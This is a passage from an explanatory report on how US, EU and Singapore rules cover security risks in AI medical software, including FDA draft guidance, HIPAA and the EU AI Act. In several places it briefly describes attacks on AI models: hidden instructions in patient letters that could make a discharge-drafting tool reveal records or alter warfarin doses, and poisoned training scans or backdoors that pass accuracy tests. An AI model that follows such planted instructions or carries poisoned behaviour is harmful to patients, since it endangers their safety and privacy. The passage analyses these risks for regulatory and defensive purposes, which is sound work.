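Prompt injection isn't on the FDA's list, although the agency says the list is not complete. Prompt injection could count as an input designed to deceive the model, but the draft describes such inputs as causing a wrong classification, which fits an image reader better than a language model.

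Under the draft, makers should explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. At a minimum they should do penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input to see whether it fails. Fuzz testing helps find crashes, but it could easily miss an attack on the model itself, just as tests with random noise would have missed the attack on the pathology models.

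Some of the defences the draft suggests are poorly matched to their threats. Its defences against forged training data, for example, include hidden watermarks, which prove who owns a model but wouldn't keep out a false label. Its advice on adversarial training is more careful, since it includes reporting any loss of accuracy and how the maker dealt with it.

The draft's ordinary performance tests might also catch some attacks, though they would probably miss a backdoor. Makers should report results by sex, age, race, hospital and type of equipment, which could expose poisoning that harms one group. They should also state any difference between the version they tested and the version they sell.

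The draft was not final in early October 2026. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, though in April the head of its device centre, Michelle Tarver, said a final version was planned, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The same list includes a first draft on generative AI, so guidance written for tools based on language models is further from being final.

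The FDA already asks makers questions based on the draft. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning, including for products whose only connection is a USB port. The law firm gives no numbers, and it advises the companies that have to answer these questions.

It attributes the increase partly to AAMI CR515:2025, the report on machine-learning devices that the FDA now recognises. CR515 describes 15 types of threat and adds AI-specific advice to AAMI's standard for managing security risks. The FDA's draft has no separate entry for two of these types, in which an attacker changes the model's result after the model has produced it or tampers with a software library used to build the model. Because the FDA recognises the report, a maker can rely on it in an application but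 doesn't have to.

| Document | Legal force | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Statute | In force since March 2023 |
| Quality management regulation | Binding | Current form in force since February 2026 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendations | Final, February 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Recommendations, once final | Draft, January 2025 |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary | Recognised by the FDA |

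### Changing a model after clearance

A maker that retrains a cleared model may need to apply to the FDA again, which takes time and discourages improvement. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025. According to the National Law Review, a plan describes the intended changes and how each will be developed and tested, and assesses their effects on safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each, as Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* explains.

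If the maker of the pneumonia reader wants to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners, its plan might require each new version to detect at least 92% of pneumonias in a test set of 5,000 scans, with no hospital's result falling by more than two percentage points. The maker can sell a new version at once if it meets both requirements, but not otherwise. If the maker wants the model to detect tuberculosis as well, it has to apply again.

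Each retraining also gives someone a chance to poison the data. A technician's 250 mislabelled scans could enter the new training set, and the resulting model could pass every accuracy test in the plan without the FDA reviewing that version. The guidance partly addresses this risk, since the testing method may have to include security risk management. A careful plan would require a record of where each new scan came from and a fresh set of attack tests. The maker could also include retraining against new attacks among the planned changes, which would get repairs to hospitals sooner.

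### What remains when software isn't a device

HIPAA's Security Rule still applies to the vendor of the discharge tool. It requires hospitals, and vendors that handle electronic patient data for them, to assess the risks to that data, protect it against leaks, improper changes and loss, control who has access to it, and record what users do. A thorough risk assessment would include hidden instructions in letters, because these could make a tool reveal another patient's record.

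But the rule is about data, not the quality of a model's answers. It doesn't require the vendor to test how the model handles hostile letters or to limit how often a draft gives the wrong dose. It also doesn't protect properly de-identified training data, so a developer could train a model on poisoned scans without breaking the rule.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule. It would make encryption and multifactor authentication compulsory with few exceptions, and require an inventory of technology, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. Vendors would have to confirm their safeguards to hospitals in writing once a year. The department aimed to finish the rule in May 2026 but does not seem to have done so. Until a final rule takes effect, only the existing duties apply. Even the stricter version would mostly improve the security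 of the systems around the model.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers. A vendor could be making a deceptive claim if it advertised its tool as immune to hidden instructions while its own tests showed otherwise. A vendor that makes no claim about hidden instructions is much less exposed. Beyond this, hospitals depend on the contract and, for some tools, on the federal model card.

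HIPAA usually doesn't protect the symptoms a patient types into a public chatbot, because the company that runs it isn't acting for her hospital. If a physician enters the same information without a suitable agreement with the company, the physician's employer may have broken the law.

### The European Union and Singapore

The EU has no equivalent of the American exception for decision support that a physician can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device under the Medical Device Regulation, and most of it must be assessed by an independent body. A tool that suggests treatments could therefore need that assessment in Groningen but no review in New York. If Mehri and colleagues are right that the discharge tool at Groningen only supports documentation, it falls outside the device rules in both places.

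The Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also state which security measures the hospital's network needs. These duties are binding but general, and they don't mention attacks on a model.

Article 15 of the AI Act more specifically requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements are binding, whereas the FDA covers the same threats in draft, non-binding guidance. But the Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards and the bodies that assess products.

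Makers of medical devices don't have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that sort emergency patients. Article 15 may not apply directly to devices even after August 2028, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform under which the Act's requirements would apply to medical devices only through future rules under device law. That reform still seems to be under negotiation.

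Two other EU laws cover some of what the device rules leave out. The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits, although some open models are exempt. This could help the discharge tool's vendor learn about weaknesses that the public safety report omits, but the Act doesn't require separate results for text hidden in tables. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many other software products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. It excludes medical devices and may also exclude tools that hospitals use only as an online service.

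The Singapore government's *Best Practices Guide for Medical Device Cybersecurity*, published in August 2026, offers advice and states that it sets no regulatory requirements. It recommends secure design and secure default settings, and says hospitals shouldn't be fully responsible for a device's security while the maker still supports it. When support ends, the hospital takes over the risks of continued use, but the maker may still have to warn the hospital of known dangers.

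### Whether to extend the rules

American law is strictest for software meant to diagnose or treat patients, but attackers can harm patients through other software too. An attacker can cause a warfarin overdose by altering a discharge draft as well as by tampering with a dose calculator. The tool that writes the discharge draft also reads more text from outsiders than most regulated image-reading software does. Yet its vendor has no federal duty to plan for vulnerability reports, repair critical flaws quickly or list the tool's components.

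The FDA can't close this gap by itself, because Congress decides what counts as a device. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI applies only to devices and, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses, sets no requirements even for those. Congress could use one idea in the paper, though. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would rate a tool by how much it does on its own and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. On that scale, an agent that orders warfarin ranks far above a tool that drafts a letter about a sprained ankle.

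In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part scale but opposes extending the scheme to software outside the legal definition of a device. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The business federation's members include health systems as well as the device makers and model developers that would bear much of the cost.

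Review delays are a problem for language models, which change often. Suppose every change to the discharge tool needed a 90-day review, and the vendor had found a flaw that could alter doses. At 100 hospitals with 30 discharges each a day, physicians would sign 270,000 summaries from the flawed version during the review. An advance update plan would avoid some of these delays, but only for changes the vendor had foreseen. Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In October 2026, the FDA's draft list of AI threats was 21 months old and did not name prompt injection.

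These are good arguments against requiring FDA clearance for every drafting tool, but much weaker ones against the duties in section 524B that apply after the sale. A vendor can receive vulnerability reports, repair critical flaws and keep a list of its components without waiting for anyone's approval. Congress could require this of vendors of any AI tool that reads patient records and produces text or actions on which treatment depends, and could add a duty to warn hospitals, which section 524B lacks. These duties would burden small vendors, though hospitals would already expect a competent vendor to do most of the work. The number of attacks they would prevent is uncertain, but they would also help with the ordinary dose errors that these tools already make.
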